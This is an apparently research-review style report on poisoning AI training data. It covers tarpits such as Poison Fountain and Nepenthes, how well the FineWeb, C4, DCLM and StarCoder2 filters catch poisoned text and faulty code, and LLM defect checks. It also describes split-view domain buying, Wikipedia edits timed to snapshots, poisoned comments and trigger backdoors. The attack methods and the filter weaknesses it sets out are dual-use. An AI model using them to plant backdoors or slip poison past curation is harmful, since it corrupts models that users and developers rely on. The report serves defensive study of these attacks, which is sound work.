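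Zhang and colleagues tried searching for smaller pieces of text instead of whole documents. From their 2,000 Poison Fountain documents, they extracted function names, package names, short sequences of code, names of people and organisations, and claims about software versions, then counted how often each one recurred. Every error that their human readers had confirmed appeared exactly once. The Fort Worth Astros, for example, appeared in only one document, so searching the web for the team would not turn up other Poison Fountain documents. The pieces that did recur were genuine, such as real function names and standard licence notices, which are also common in legitimate code.

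The team also tested whether a program could spot invented names by comparing them with a list of real ones. They built the list from half of The Stack, a large collection of source code, and tried it on the other half. The program flagged 61.5% of the genuine names as fabricated, because a real name missing from the list looks the same as an invented one. A longer list would help, but programmers create new names every day.

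Matching hashes could still help find traps that use a fixed pool of pages. If several websites installed the same pool, a bulk search of the index could find identical hashes on unrelated hosts. This would fail if each page included its host's name, for instance in its links, because the copies would then differ. Zhang and colleagues did not try this search.

### One page in FineWeb

Zhang and colleagues searched FineWeb for the captured pages to find out whether any had reached a training set. FineWeb keeps each document's URL and capture time.

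*FineWeb* contains more than 18.5 trillion tokens from crawls up to June 2025, according to its Hugging Face page. Poison Fountain appeared in December 2025, so its output can't be in this version. Of the three sources, only the Nepenthes maze had captures early enough to be included, with 53 pages in four of the 2025 crawls.

The researchers searched the FineWeb documents from two of those crawls, February and May 2025, which together held 36 of the 53 captured maze pages and contributed more than 443 million documents to FineWeb. One of those documents was a maze page. Its text includes the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch" and then mentions the population of Las Vegas. FineWeb's language filter had scored the page as English with a confidence of 0.985, well above the required 0.65. A high score is expected because a Markov chain trained on English produces English words in a plausible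 local order.

Zhang and colleagues could not use a hash to match this document to its capture, since the text FineWeb extracts from a raw page has a different hash from the page itself. *The FineWeb Datasets* explains that the pipeline starts from raw pages because Common Crawl's ready-made text files kept too many menus and other repeated elements. The researchers instead compared the capture times, which agreed to the second, and concluded that the FineWeb document and the archived page came from the same fetch.

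The two searched crawls contribute about 340 billion tokens to FineWeb, a little under 2% of the dataset, according to Hugging Face's counts. Most of FineWeb dates from before January 2025, when Nepenthes did not yet exist, so this percentage understates how thorough the search was. The search covered about a third of FineWeb's text from 2025 and two-thirds of the maze pages that could have been in the dataset.

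In the team's reconstruction of the FineWeb pipeline, 3.0% of archived maze pages survived, so the team could expect about one of the 36 to reach the dataset. They found one, but this is a weak test of the 3.0% figure. If each page independently had a 3% chance of surviving, the probability of finding none would be about one in three, and the probability of finding two or more would be only slightly lower. At the same rate, the 17 captures in the two crawls they did not search would add about 0.5 pages on average.

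The discovery shows that tarpit text can reach a released training set, but not that any particular model learned from it. Hugging Face added the 2025 crawls to FineWeb in July 2025, so a model trained on an earlier version would not have had this page in its FineWeb data.

### What the list misses

A source list lets dataset builders exclude pages from known traps without judging their content, so a function call with one wrong argument is as easy to exclude as a page of gibberish. Zhang and colleagues recommend that AI developers use community disclosures for this reason. Builders lose little good text if they block only the trap's own pages. Blocking the whole website of the blogger who built a tarpit, for example, would also remove the blog.

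But the method depends on people saying where their traps are. Someone planting a backdoor has good reason to keep quiet, even if people who run traps as a protest may enjoy the publicity. The team classified 45 Reddit threads that mentioned Poison Fountain, and about 12 included a claim that someone had deployed a tool, but the list of eight addresses includes only one independent deployment of Poison Fountain. People seem more willing to say they run a trap than to say where it is. The team also searched only Reddit, and suggests that future work look at platforms such as X and Discord.

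The main gap is therefore traps that owners deploy on ordinary domains without disclosing them. An owner can add a forwarding rule to a website that has published real articles for years, and nothing in the index would distinguish the poisoned captures from the rest.

The archive also contains only what Common Crawl's own crawler received. If a website forwards GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, to Poison Fountain but gives everyone else the real article, Common Crawl stores the real article. An analyst could check every archived page of that site and find nothing wrong, even though GPTBot had collected poisoned text from it.

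### From a public archive to closed corpora

The small counts in Common Crawl itself are fairly reassuring about the traps that the researchers found. General damage to a model depends on the poison's share of the training data, and even with the Iocaine documents included, that share is only a few thousand pages among billions. The 14 Poison Fountain documents have no trigger, and they are also far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues.

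The counts are a minimum, and nobody can scale them up to estimate how much trap output an AI company holds. A commercial crawler may have collected far more. GPTBot made 150.7 million requests to Silvers's fictional company website alone, more than 200,000 times the number of captures that Zhang and colleagues verified in six months of Common Crawl. But a company may have noticed such a site and discarded everything from it.

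Outsiders can't settle this without the companies' records. A company could look up the same addresses in its records if it kept the address and capture time of each document.

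## Whether quality filters remove tarpit text and faulty code

If nobody has disclosed a trap's address, a corpus builder has to identify its pages by their content. The curation pipeline's filters are the first programs to examine that content, and people who follow the poisoning tools disagree about whether the filters remove the tools' output. Zhang and colleagues read 43 Reddit threads with testable claims about this output. In 11 threads, people asserted that the output passes the filters, and in 16 they expected the filters to remove it. The researchers then ran samples through their own reconstructions of four public pipelines.

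### What the filters check

Three of the four pipelines process web pages. All three identify the language and remove duplicates, but they differ in the other steps:

| Pipeline | Text taken from the page | Rules for the text | Learned quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | main text only | Gopher's, most of C4's, three of its own | none |
| C4 | whole page | its own, line by line | none |
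| DCLM-baseline | main text only | RefinedWeb's | yes |

The Gopher rules, which were used to filter the training data of an older language model, limit things like a document's length, repetition and share of common words. C4 drops every line that doesn't end in a punctuation mark and every page that contains a curly bracket, a common sign of program code.

*The FineWeb Datasets* explains how FineWeb's developers chose their own three rules. They computed more than 50 statistics for a better and a worse version of the same crawl, and used the ones that differed most to write 16 candidate rules. They then trained small models on the filtered text and kept the three rules that raised benchmark scores most, without ever testing whether a document was true. The three rules remove documents in which hardly any lines end in punctuation, most lines are very short, or too much of the text is in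 repeated lines.

DCLM-baseline adds a classifier that scores how closely a page resembles a set of good examples. According to *DataComp-LM* (2024), the good examples were 200,000 texts from a collection of instructions with answers and a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The bad examples were ordinary web pages. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a classifier trained this way made systematic mistakes. It may have learned to give low scores to news articles, which are common on the web but rare among the good examples.

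StarCoder2, the fourth pipeline, takes files from code repositories. It removes near-duplicates, machine-generated files, and files with very long lines or too few letters and digits. Volunteers also helped set the rules for its predecessor. *StarCoder* (2023) describes how they looked through 50 to 100 files of each type to confirm that the files seemed to be normal code written by humans, a check that a tidy program with a mistake in it would pass.

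Developers still use these methods. *CuraWeb* (2026) follows the preprocessing of FineWeb and DCLM, and *MidTool* (2026) adapts StarCoder's rules on line length and the share of letters. The first filtering level in *UltraData-Code* (2026) applies format-specific cleaning and removes near-duplicates, leaving 3.98 billion files.

### The samples and what they were compared with

Zhang and colleagues collected their 2,000 Poison Fountain responses in August 2026. They sorted the responses into 968 texts and 1,003 code files and set aside 29 that were mixed or unreadable. They also took 2,000 pages from a local copy of Iocaine and generated 4,000 with Nepenthes, half from a Markov chain trained on old books and half from one trained on web text.

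To compare the survival rates with those of ordinary material, the researchers took 2,000 documents each from FineWeb and The Stack. These documents had already passed similar filters, so they should pass at a high rate. For a fairer comparison, the researchers added the 1,904 raw Common Crawl responses and 2,000 raw files from 104 GitHub repositories. Most Poison Fountain text reads like technical documentation, so they also took 2,000 documents of similar length from the real documentation of seven open-source projects.

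### Faulty code passes like any other code

Three team members checked 164 of the Poison Fountain code files by hand and found at least one defect in 109 of them (66.5%). They counted four kinds of defect: calls to nonexistent functions, misuse of real ones, false factual claims, and broken logic. In one file, all the function calls are valid, but the program records a blank when there is a value to save and saves the value when there isn't one.

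The StarCoder2 filter kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, compared with 95.0% of the raw GitHub files and 95.3% of The Stack. Filtering barely changed the share of defective files, which was 65.2% among the audited files that it kept.

The 93.6% rate applies only if someone uploads the code to a public repository, because StarCoder2 takes its files from repositories and Poison Fountain sends its output to web crawlers. The audit also has no comparison group. GitHub is full of accidental bugs, and the audit didn't measure how many real files would fail the same inspection.

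Zhang and colleagues also did not train a model on anything they collected. Their results show that the faulty code gets through the filters, but not how much it would harm a model trained on it.

### Low survival rates for prose

The results for text look much better at first:

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
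| Raw Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Documents from FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |
| Nepenthes, trained on books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, trained on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |

DCLM-baseline removed nearly all the text it was tested on, poisoned or not: 99.9% of the Poison Fountain text, 99.8% of the real documentation, and 98.8% of the documents from FineWeb. Its high removal rate for poison is therefore little evidence that it can distinguish poison from ordinary text.

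FineWeb's 13.0% has a similar explanation. A single Gopher rule, which requires most words in a document to contain a letter, caused 97.2% of the removals of Poison Fountain text. Technical documentation probably breaks this rule because it contains many numbers and stand-alone symbols. FineWeb kept 1.6% of the Poison Fountain text that reads like documentation, but only 0.3% of real documentation.

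Other kinds of Poison Fountain text must have survived far more often to bring the average up to 13.0%. In a sample of 50 texts, 41 were in the style of documentation and seven were news. If those proportions hold for the whole set, roughly 65% of the texts not in the style of documentation survived. This estimate is rough because the sample is small, but it suggests that FineWeb would be much more likely to keep a false news report than a false manual.

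Poison Fountain text survived FineWeb and C4 at higher rates than raw web pages did, but only 28.1% of the raw pages were in English, and these pipelines discard the rest. Among the raw pages that passed the language filter, 33.2% survived FineWeb and 46.8% survived C4. Compared with these English pages, Poison Fountain text survived FineWeb at a lower rate and C4 at about the same rate.

### Tarpit pages and their punctuation

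FineWeb's extraction program found no main text in 1,999 of the 2,000 Iocaine pages because they have no article, so it passed nothing from those 1,999 to the filters.

Nepenthes text has normal word lengths and a normal share of common words, and nearly all of the pages pass the Gopher quality rules. FineWeb removes most of them with its own rules, C4 with its punctuation rule, and DCLM-baseline with its classifier. DCLM-baseline still kept ten times as large a share of the Nepenthes pages as of the raw crawl. Almost every Nepenthes page passed its language filter, compared with 24.3% of the raw pages.

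These low rates depend on how the pages are formatted. The blogger's self-built tarpit also serves Markov text, yet 69.1% of its archived pages passed FineWeb's filters. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt its page format and filled it with nonsense from their own Markov chain. The filters kept 91.9% of these pages, but 16.4% when the researchers removed only the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs.

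Both versions were equally meaningless, so the filter was responding to the punctuation. A builder therefore can't use one tarpit's survival rate to predict another's, or even that of the same tarpit after an update.

### Why fluent falsehoods look normal to a language model

Some corpus builders have filtered text by perplexity, the measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *N* tokens, the formula is

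perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ )

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to token *i* after reading the tokens before it. A perplexity of 31 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 31 equally likely tokens. CC-100, an older dataset, kept only text with a low perplexity. None of the four pipelines that Zhang and colleagues tested has such a filter, so they tested one separately.

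The perplexity filter worked well on Nepenthes, whose Markov chain produces sentences that drift in ways a language model assigns low probability to. After the researchers stripped out the HTML, only about 1% of the Nepenthes pages passed the filter. They had to strip it first because tags are highly predictable. With the tags left in, 68.1% of the pages from the book-trained version passed.

But the perplexity filter does not work against Poison Fountain. The median perplexity of Poison Fountain's text was 31, lower than the 42 of real text from FineWeb, so a filter that removes unpredictable text would remove the real text first. Poison Fountain's text was also more predictable than FineWeb's to two larger language models.

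The averaging in the formula helps explain this. Suppose a 500-token article has a perplexity of 31, and someone replaces one word with a false one that the model rates a thousand times less likely. The perplexity is multiplied by 1,000^(1/500), which raises it about 1.4%, to 31.4. Unpoisoned articles differ from one another by far more than that. Many false words raise perplexity even less, because a language model may assign a wrong date or version number almost the same probability as the right one.

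Filtering by perplexity can also make the trained model worse. *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing training text from a corpus that other filters had already cleaned. Models trained on text from the middle of the perplexity range were worse at predicting new text from that corpus than models trained on a random selection. A builder might still use a perplexity filter against tarpits, but would have to weigh the few thousand pages it might catch against the loss of good text.

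### Learned scores reward a style

Zhang and colleagues tested two learned classifiers, which can use more information than a fixed rule and so might be better at detecting problems.

The first is the classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb. According to *The FineWeb Datasets*, the developers had a large language model rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings. This smaller model scored faulty text from Poison Fountain slightly higher (1.21) than FineWeb text (1.14). FineWeb-Edu keeps only pages that score at least 3, so it would exclude most of both kinds of text.

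The second classifier, DCLM-baseline's, rated 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text as good enough to keep, but only 11.2% of the real English pages from the raw crawl. It also accepted 89.7% of Iocaine's pages, which contain no article. It rejects most Nepenthes pages, so it has some use against generated text. But it was trained to recognise a style of writing, and a confident explanation can have that style even when it contains a factual error.

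Given the 42.6% figure, the pipeline's 0.1% survival rate looks fragile, because the rule about letters removed most of the Poison Fountain text before it reached the classifier. That rule also removes nearly all genuine documentation, so a builder who wants a model to learn from manuals has good reason to relax it. Relaxing it would probably let in a lot of the faulty text too.

### Poison that is known to work

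Poison Fountain's effect on models is unproven, so Zhang and colleagues also tested three sets of poisoned examples from published attacks that did change a model's behaviour. The first has 445 film reviews with a rare word as the trigger, the second has 180 examples for a code-completion model, and the third has 2,000 examples that teach a chatbot to answer harmful requests when a trigger is present. Each poisoned example has a clean counterpart.

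The survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, in the pipelines or under the separate filters. Some poisoned chatbot examples survived more often than the clean ones, because the attack replaces a short refusal with a full answer, and short documents fail more often. The trigger words in the film reviews did not change the reviews' survival rate in any of the text pipelines, but they lowered it by 3.4 points under the separate filters, entirely because of the perplexity filter.

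The test shows that the filters barely react to such poison, but not how often it would get from a website into a corpus, because these attacks weren't designed as web pages.

### Can a language model find the mistakes?

An alternative is to check whether a document is correct. Zhang and colleagues asked six language models to look for the same four kinds of defect in the 322 documents that people had audited, and measured how well the models' verdicts agreed with the human ones.

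Simple agreement is misleading here. The people found 68.0% of the documents defective, so a program that called every document defective would agree with them 68.0% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the model and the people each label a document defective. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For example, Kimi-K2's labels matched the people's on 80% of the documents. It flagged 59.6% of them as defective, and the people flagged 68.0%. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 0.596 × 0.680 + 0.404 × 0.320, which is about 53.5%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.535) / (1 − 0.535) = 0.57.

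| Model | Documents flagged | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 59.6% | 80% | 0.57 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 63.0% | 80% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.6% | 77% | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69.3% | 74% | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 73% | 0.31 |
| GLM-4-32B | 38.2% | 55% | 0.16 |

The three people agreed at 0.92 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two judges. The defects are therefore clear enough that careful readers can agree on them.

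DeepSeek-V3.2 estimated the overall defect rate almost exactly, at 69.3%, but often flagged the wrong documents. The six models came closest to the human results on nonexistent functions and false facts, which they could check one line at a time. All six undercounted broken logic and misuse of real functions, because detecting those defects requires reading the whole document.

Kimi-K2's figures imply that it flagged about 19 of the 103 documents in which people had found nothing wrong, a false positive rate of around 18%. It missed about a fifth of the defective ones. At that false positive rate, a web-scale training set would produce too many false alarms to review by hand, but its builder might accept losing those documents, since FineWeb's own three rules removed about 22% of the text in a test. However, all 103 documents came from Poison Fountain, and the rate for ordinary web pages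 could be quite different.

The researchers used a single prompt and didn't adjust it to improve the results. GPT-5.4-mini is also small by its maker's standards. Stronger models would probably do better, but running them on a whole corpus would be expensive. FineWeb-Edu's small classifier alone took 6,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, and its developers used the large model on only 460,000 pages.

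Meng and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash count the false claims and invalid reasoning steps in part of an ordinary training corpus, then let an AI agent use the counts to choose training documents. The resulting model scored 0.95021 on a measure of prediction error, where lower is better. With only two simple statistics, document length and variety of wording, the score was 0.95043. Such a small gain hardly justifies the expense of running Gemini. However, the experiment tested general quality, and the corpus had no known poison, so it doesn't show whether the counts would help detect poisoned text.

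### Imports, test runs and facts

Automatically checking whether the libraries that a file imports exist is a poor way to find poisoned code, because real code often depends on private or outdated libraries. One of the Poison Fountain files does import something with a garbled name, but the researchers' check found imports it couldn't resolve in only 3.0% of the Poison Fountain files, compared with 10.0% of the files from The Stack. Even in a corpus with equal numbers of each, the check would flag more than three genuine files for every poisoned one. Checking the grammar of the code would catch almost none of the Poison Fountain code, because 99.7% of it is valid.

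Running the code is a stricter test, and several developers now apply it to code that language models have written for training. *ExecVerify* (2026) describes running about 480,000 program-input pairs and discarding the 18% that crashed, took too long or produced unsuitable output. In *PrivCode++* (2026), the same kind of test removed 34.38% of the generated programs.

Files from the web are harder to run. Many are fragments of larger projects and need particular libraries or data, and running a stranger's code is a security risk. Even code that runs without an error may be faulty, since a program with a reversed condition can finish normally and give the wrong answer.

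*PrivCode++* has a second check that might catch such a program. Another language model describes what the code does, and the filter compares the description with the instruction the code was supposed to carry out. Crawled files rarely come with an instruction. A file's comments could be used instead, but a poisoning service writes those too.

For factual claims, *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) uses a language model to judge generated answers before they go into a training set. Its prompt is to be strict about errors but to accept a statement when unsure. This keeps many good answers that would otherwise be rejected, but it also admits falsehoods the model can't detect, probably including an invented match report about a minor team.

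These three projects check material that their own developers generated, where the purpose of each program or answer is known. None tested whether the checks find deliberate errors in crawled data.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, states that much of the models' training data is unverified. The developers included records of AI agents' failed attempts because they think these still teach a model to explore a codebase, plan and recover from errors. They repeated only the correct records in the last phase of training. This policy may be sensible for unintentional failures, but a builder who applies it to crawled code has no check that would stop a deliberate error.

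## Poison placed on sites that are not themselves suspect

When filters can't find the errors in a document, a corpus builder can still judge it by its source. This works for a known trap, where every page is bad. It works much less well on an ordinary site where the poison is a single reader's comment, or a version of a page that existed for twenty minutes. Blocking the whole site would also remove its good pages.

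*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) first described two versions of this problem. In the first, the content at a web address can change after someone has added the address to a dataset. In the second, someone can edit a page just before a scheduled snapshot, which preserves the edit even if a moderator removes it minutes later.

### Buying an old address

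Many image datasets are only lists of links. LAION-400M, for example, has about 408 million image addresses, each with a caption. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage maintainers from distributing the images themselves, so users download them from the original websites, sometimes years later. A user may therefore get a different image from the one the maintainers saw. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this difference *split-view poisoning*.

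An attacker can plant poisoned data by buying domain names that their owners have let expire. The buyer then controls what every address under that name returns. Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten datasets and found that 0.71% of LAION-400M's images were on expired domains. At 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of any of the ten datasets (about 40,000 images for LAION-400M) for less than $60 a year.

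Older datasets have more dead links, but new ones have some too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

The researchers bought several of these domains to see whether anyone still used the links. Over six months, they returned an error message to every request and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. For each of several targets, they then replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model that matches images with captions. The model gave the attacker's chosen label to 60% of the target images.

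Judging a site by its record also fails when an attacker buys its expired domain. A reputation score based on ten years of harmless pages would be badly wrong the day after the sale.

Text corpora made from Common Crawl are less exposed to split-view poisoning because the archive stores the pages themselves, and everyone who downloads a page gets the same bytes. However, someone who buys an expired domain could publish new pages there and wait for the next crawl.

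### What a content hash can prove

Carlini and colleagues proposed that maintainers publish a hash of each image along with its address. The user's download program computes the hash again and discards any image that doesn't match. This stops split-view poisoning completely if the maintainers computed the hashes before any attack.

The protection also rejects harmless images, such as those a website has resized. Of the 3.3 million images in the Conceptual Captions 3M dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched copies from 2018. A user who enforced the hashes would lose two-thirds of the dataset. A *perceptual hash*, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep many of these images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it.

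By 2024, when the paper was published, the maintainers of six datasets, including Conceptual Captions 3M and LAION-400M, had added hashes, and Carlini and colleagues had added an option to check them to the most popular download program. But the LAION-400M maintainers made the hashes optional because, according to Carlini and colleagues, many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. Two older face datasets had included hashes for years, but nearly all the download programs for those datasets ignored them. Three datasets released after the paper's first version, including RefinedWeb, had no hashes.

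A matching hash proves only that the content hasn't changed since the maintainer collected it. For a general web crawl, there is no earlier, trusted version to compare with. If a page was already poisoned when Common Crawl fetched it, the hash will still match.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles twice a month, and training sets normally use these copies instead of the live site. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random moment would probably be gone before the next copy is made.

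Wikipedia copied its articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would copy a given article, usually to within about half an hour. They call a malicious edit made just before the copy *frontrunning poisoning*.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. The estimate combines predictions of when each article will be copied into a Wikipedia snapshot with 18 months of records showing how quickly editors undo changes. The researchers made no edits themselves. The figure assumes one attempt on every article and no countermeasures. In practice, Wikipedia would block anyone who edited on that scale, so the figure is more useful as a rough chance of success for a single edit.

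The same calculation for 35 other languages gave a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict. Datasets in those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

One defence is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period. If editors need a time Δ to find a bad edit and the copying takes a time *T*, the share of articles protected from a single badly timed edit is

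1 − Δ/*T*

With an average of 2.5 hours for Δ and 24 hours for *T*, this is about 90%. An attacker who keeps restoring the edit would do better than the formula suggests.

Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Editors make about half of their reversions within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the wait would cut the vandalism left after five minutes to about a fifth. The delay is a minor drawback, but the method depends on someone noticing the edit. It would work less well on obscure articles and in languages with few moderators, and it would not catch a false date that looks right to everyone.

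Carlini and colleagues told Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, about the problem, and Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged it. The paper does not report any change to the snapshot procedure.

### What governments recommend

In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA adopted these defences in guidance it wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (*New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, 2025).

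*AI Data Security*, in the edition published by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC, 2025), advises dataset maintainers to publish hashes and users to discard any data that doesn't match. It also advises maintainers to periodically download the content at their links again and remove or review whatever has changed. Organisations that take snapshots are advised to randomise the order in which they take them or allow time for review before release. The NSA's edition (2025) also recommends keeping a signed record of where data came from, in which people can add entries but not alter old ones.

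This advice is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. It is not evidence that the companies training the largest models have adopted any of it.

The agencies offer much less help with crawled data. They acknowledge that it has no trusted curator to detect bad edits and no original version to hash. They suggest relying on consensus, for instance by trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. They advise organisations that lack the resources for proper checks not to use crawled data until there are better ways to establish trust. Few organisations could check billions of pages, so most would have to give up crawled data if they took this advice literally.

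Consensus is a poor test for much of the web's most useful text. A manual may be the only documentation for an obscure program, and a local newspaper may be the only outlet to report a council meeting. The agencies also suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poison, but this did little against the simple backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested later in 2025.

### From a comment box to a training set

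Posting a comment requires neither a purchased domain nor careful timing. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a poisoned comment would reach a training set by multiplying three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

For the first number, the researchers searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl for traces of comment software and found them on 3.4%. This is the weakest of the three estimates, because a page that displays comments may not accept new ones from strangers. In another count, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (22.6%) had a form that anyone could use without an account. Counting only pages with such a form lowers the result from 0.13% to about 0.03%. An attacker could open accounts on some of the other sites, but moderators and spam filters would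 stop some comments, and a stored page doesn't show how many.

The second number comes from the simulation in which the researchers replaced the comments in stored pages with test text, in this case short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They didn't post on real websites because doing so could have harmed the sites and their readers. To check that the simulation was realistic, they installed the blogging software WordPress on their own computers, posted comments and confirmed that the extracted text contained them.

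The simulation therefore leaves out everything that happens between posting and crawling. If a moderator deletes a comment after an hour, a crawler that arrives the next day will not collect it.

The third number, 5.5%, is the share of the remaining pages that passed the filters for the Dolma 3 corpus. Pages with their original comments passed at a similar rate, 7.2%. Graf and colleagues had a language model revise the test comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but survival did not increase significantly. Both results make sense because the filters score whole pages, so revising one comment helps an attacker little.

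The 0.13% is each crawled page's chance of inclusion, not the poisoned share of a training set. Graf and colleagues point out that it exceeds Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. For that comparison to apply, an attacker would have to try every page in Common Crawl.

They also calculate that, at 0.13%, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into a corpus, though only about 6,300 of those pages would have comments. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough for a simple backdoor. The attack may take more effort than this, because those documents averaged almost 1,700 tokens, more than 30 times the length of a test comment, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect.

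### Why advertisements failed

Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in stored Common Crawl pages, even though buying ad space seems like an even easier way to put text on other people's websites, since anyone can do it through an automated exchange. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because a visitor's browser normally fetches the advertisement after the page loads, using programs that Common Crawl doesn't run.

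Some other crawlers do run scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most ad slots now filled, but 75.9% of them held a frame from another website, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page. Another 5.6% contained text in the page itself, but none of it came from an advertiser; it was either Google's suggested topics or stray program code.

The advertising industry's technical design kept the advertisements out, so no filter had to recognise them as hostile. The result doesn't cover sponsored articles or other advertisements that a site's owner places directly in a page.

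### The effect on trained models

Graf and colleagues also tested whether text like this changes a model. They wrote short passages favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault or Boeing over Airbus, and mixed them into the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They gave each model pairs of statements that differed only in which company they praised, and counted how often it assigned the attacker's version a higher probability. An unbiased model would score about 50%.

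They repeated the test after poison-free *instruction tuning*, a shorter round of training on example conversations. The table gives the rise in the score, in percentage points, over a clean model of the same size. The percentages in the headings are the poison's share of the training tokens.

| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% | Before tuning, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% | After tuning, 0.1% |
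|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Before tuning, even the smallest share of poison clearly affected the larger models. This doesn't necessarily mean they were easier to influence, because they also trained on more poison. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same percentage, the largest trained on 20 times as much poison as the smallest. For the largest model, 0.001% is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length used in the simulation.

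Tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift caused by the largest dose, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept 14%. That 14% is 2.6 points, which is hard to distinguish from noise because the clean models' scores after tuning ranged from 51.3% to 56.5%.

The passages in the table were formatted as conversations between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. Passages in ordinary prose worked almost as well before tuning, but after tuning they had no positive effect on the largest model. On this evidence, comments can bias an untuned model, but the bias may not reach users of the finished one. Commercial models are far larger and are tuned differently, so the experiment doesn't settle the question for them.

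### Rewriting the data

To improve quality, some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. This could also remove poison. Graf and colleagues put four kinds of poison into pages that had passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Poison | What they looked for afterwards | Pages where it survived |
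|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeated instructions after a trigger | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The harmful answer | 70.0% |
| Claims that one company is better | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting training data is a promising defence against backdoors triggered by an odd string of characters, because a paraphrase leaves the string out. Without the string, a harmful answer can no longer teach a model to respond to that trigger, but it could still teach the model harmful content.

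Rewriting is a weak defence against false claims, because a good paraphrase is supposed to preserve a text's claims. It can also make false claims harder to find. Once a model has rewritten a comment as encyclopedia prose, searching the corpus for the original wording won't find it, and nothing in the style suggests that a stranger wrote it. A false statement from a poisoning service would probably survive rewriting too, though Graf and colleagues did not test one.

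### Three proposed detectors

Graf and colleagues propose three ways to find or limit poisoned comments. They did not build or test any of them, so the false positives below are inferred from how each would work.

*Comment-aware extraction* would remove readers' comments or filter them more strictly than the main text. Its advantage is that it leaves the article in place. It is also practical, since WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages with comments, and a program that recognises its standard layout would cover most of them.

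The likely false positives are pages where the comments are the most valuable part. Readers write nearly everything on a forum or question-and-answer site, and the best comment under a programming guide may point out a mistake in the guide. A builder could exempt well-known forums, but attackers can post there too. The method also doesn't address a poisoned article on a purchased domain.

The second proposal, *provenance-aware filtering*, would flag pages that let anyone post without an account, or give them less weight in training. By the counts above, these are about 0.8% of crawled pages, so a builder could delete them all without losing much data. But almost none of them would contain poison, and a flag would apply to the whole page, including any honest article on it. The filter would probably hurt mainly small blogs whose owners never changed the default settings. An attacker could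 avoid it by registering an account on a site that requires one.

This signal is better suited to deciding where to apply comment-aware extraction. A builder could keep the article on an open page and remove only its comments. To do this, the builder would need the crawl's raw pages, because the extracted text no longer contains the comment form.

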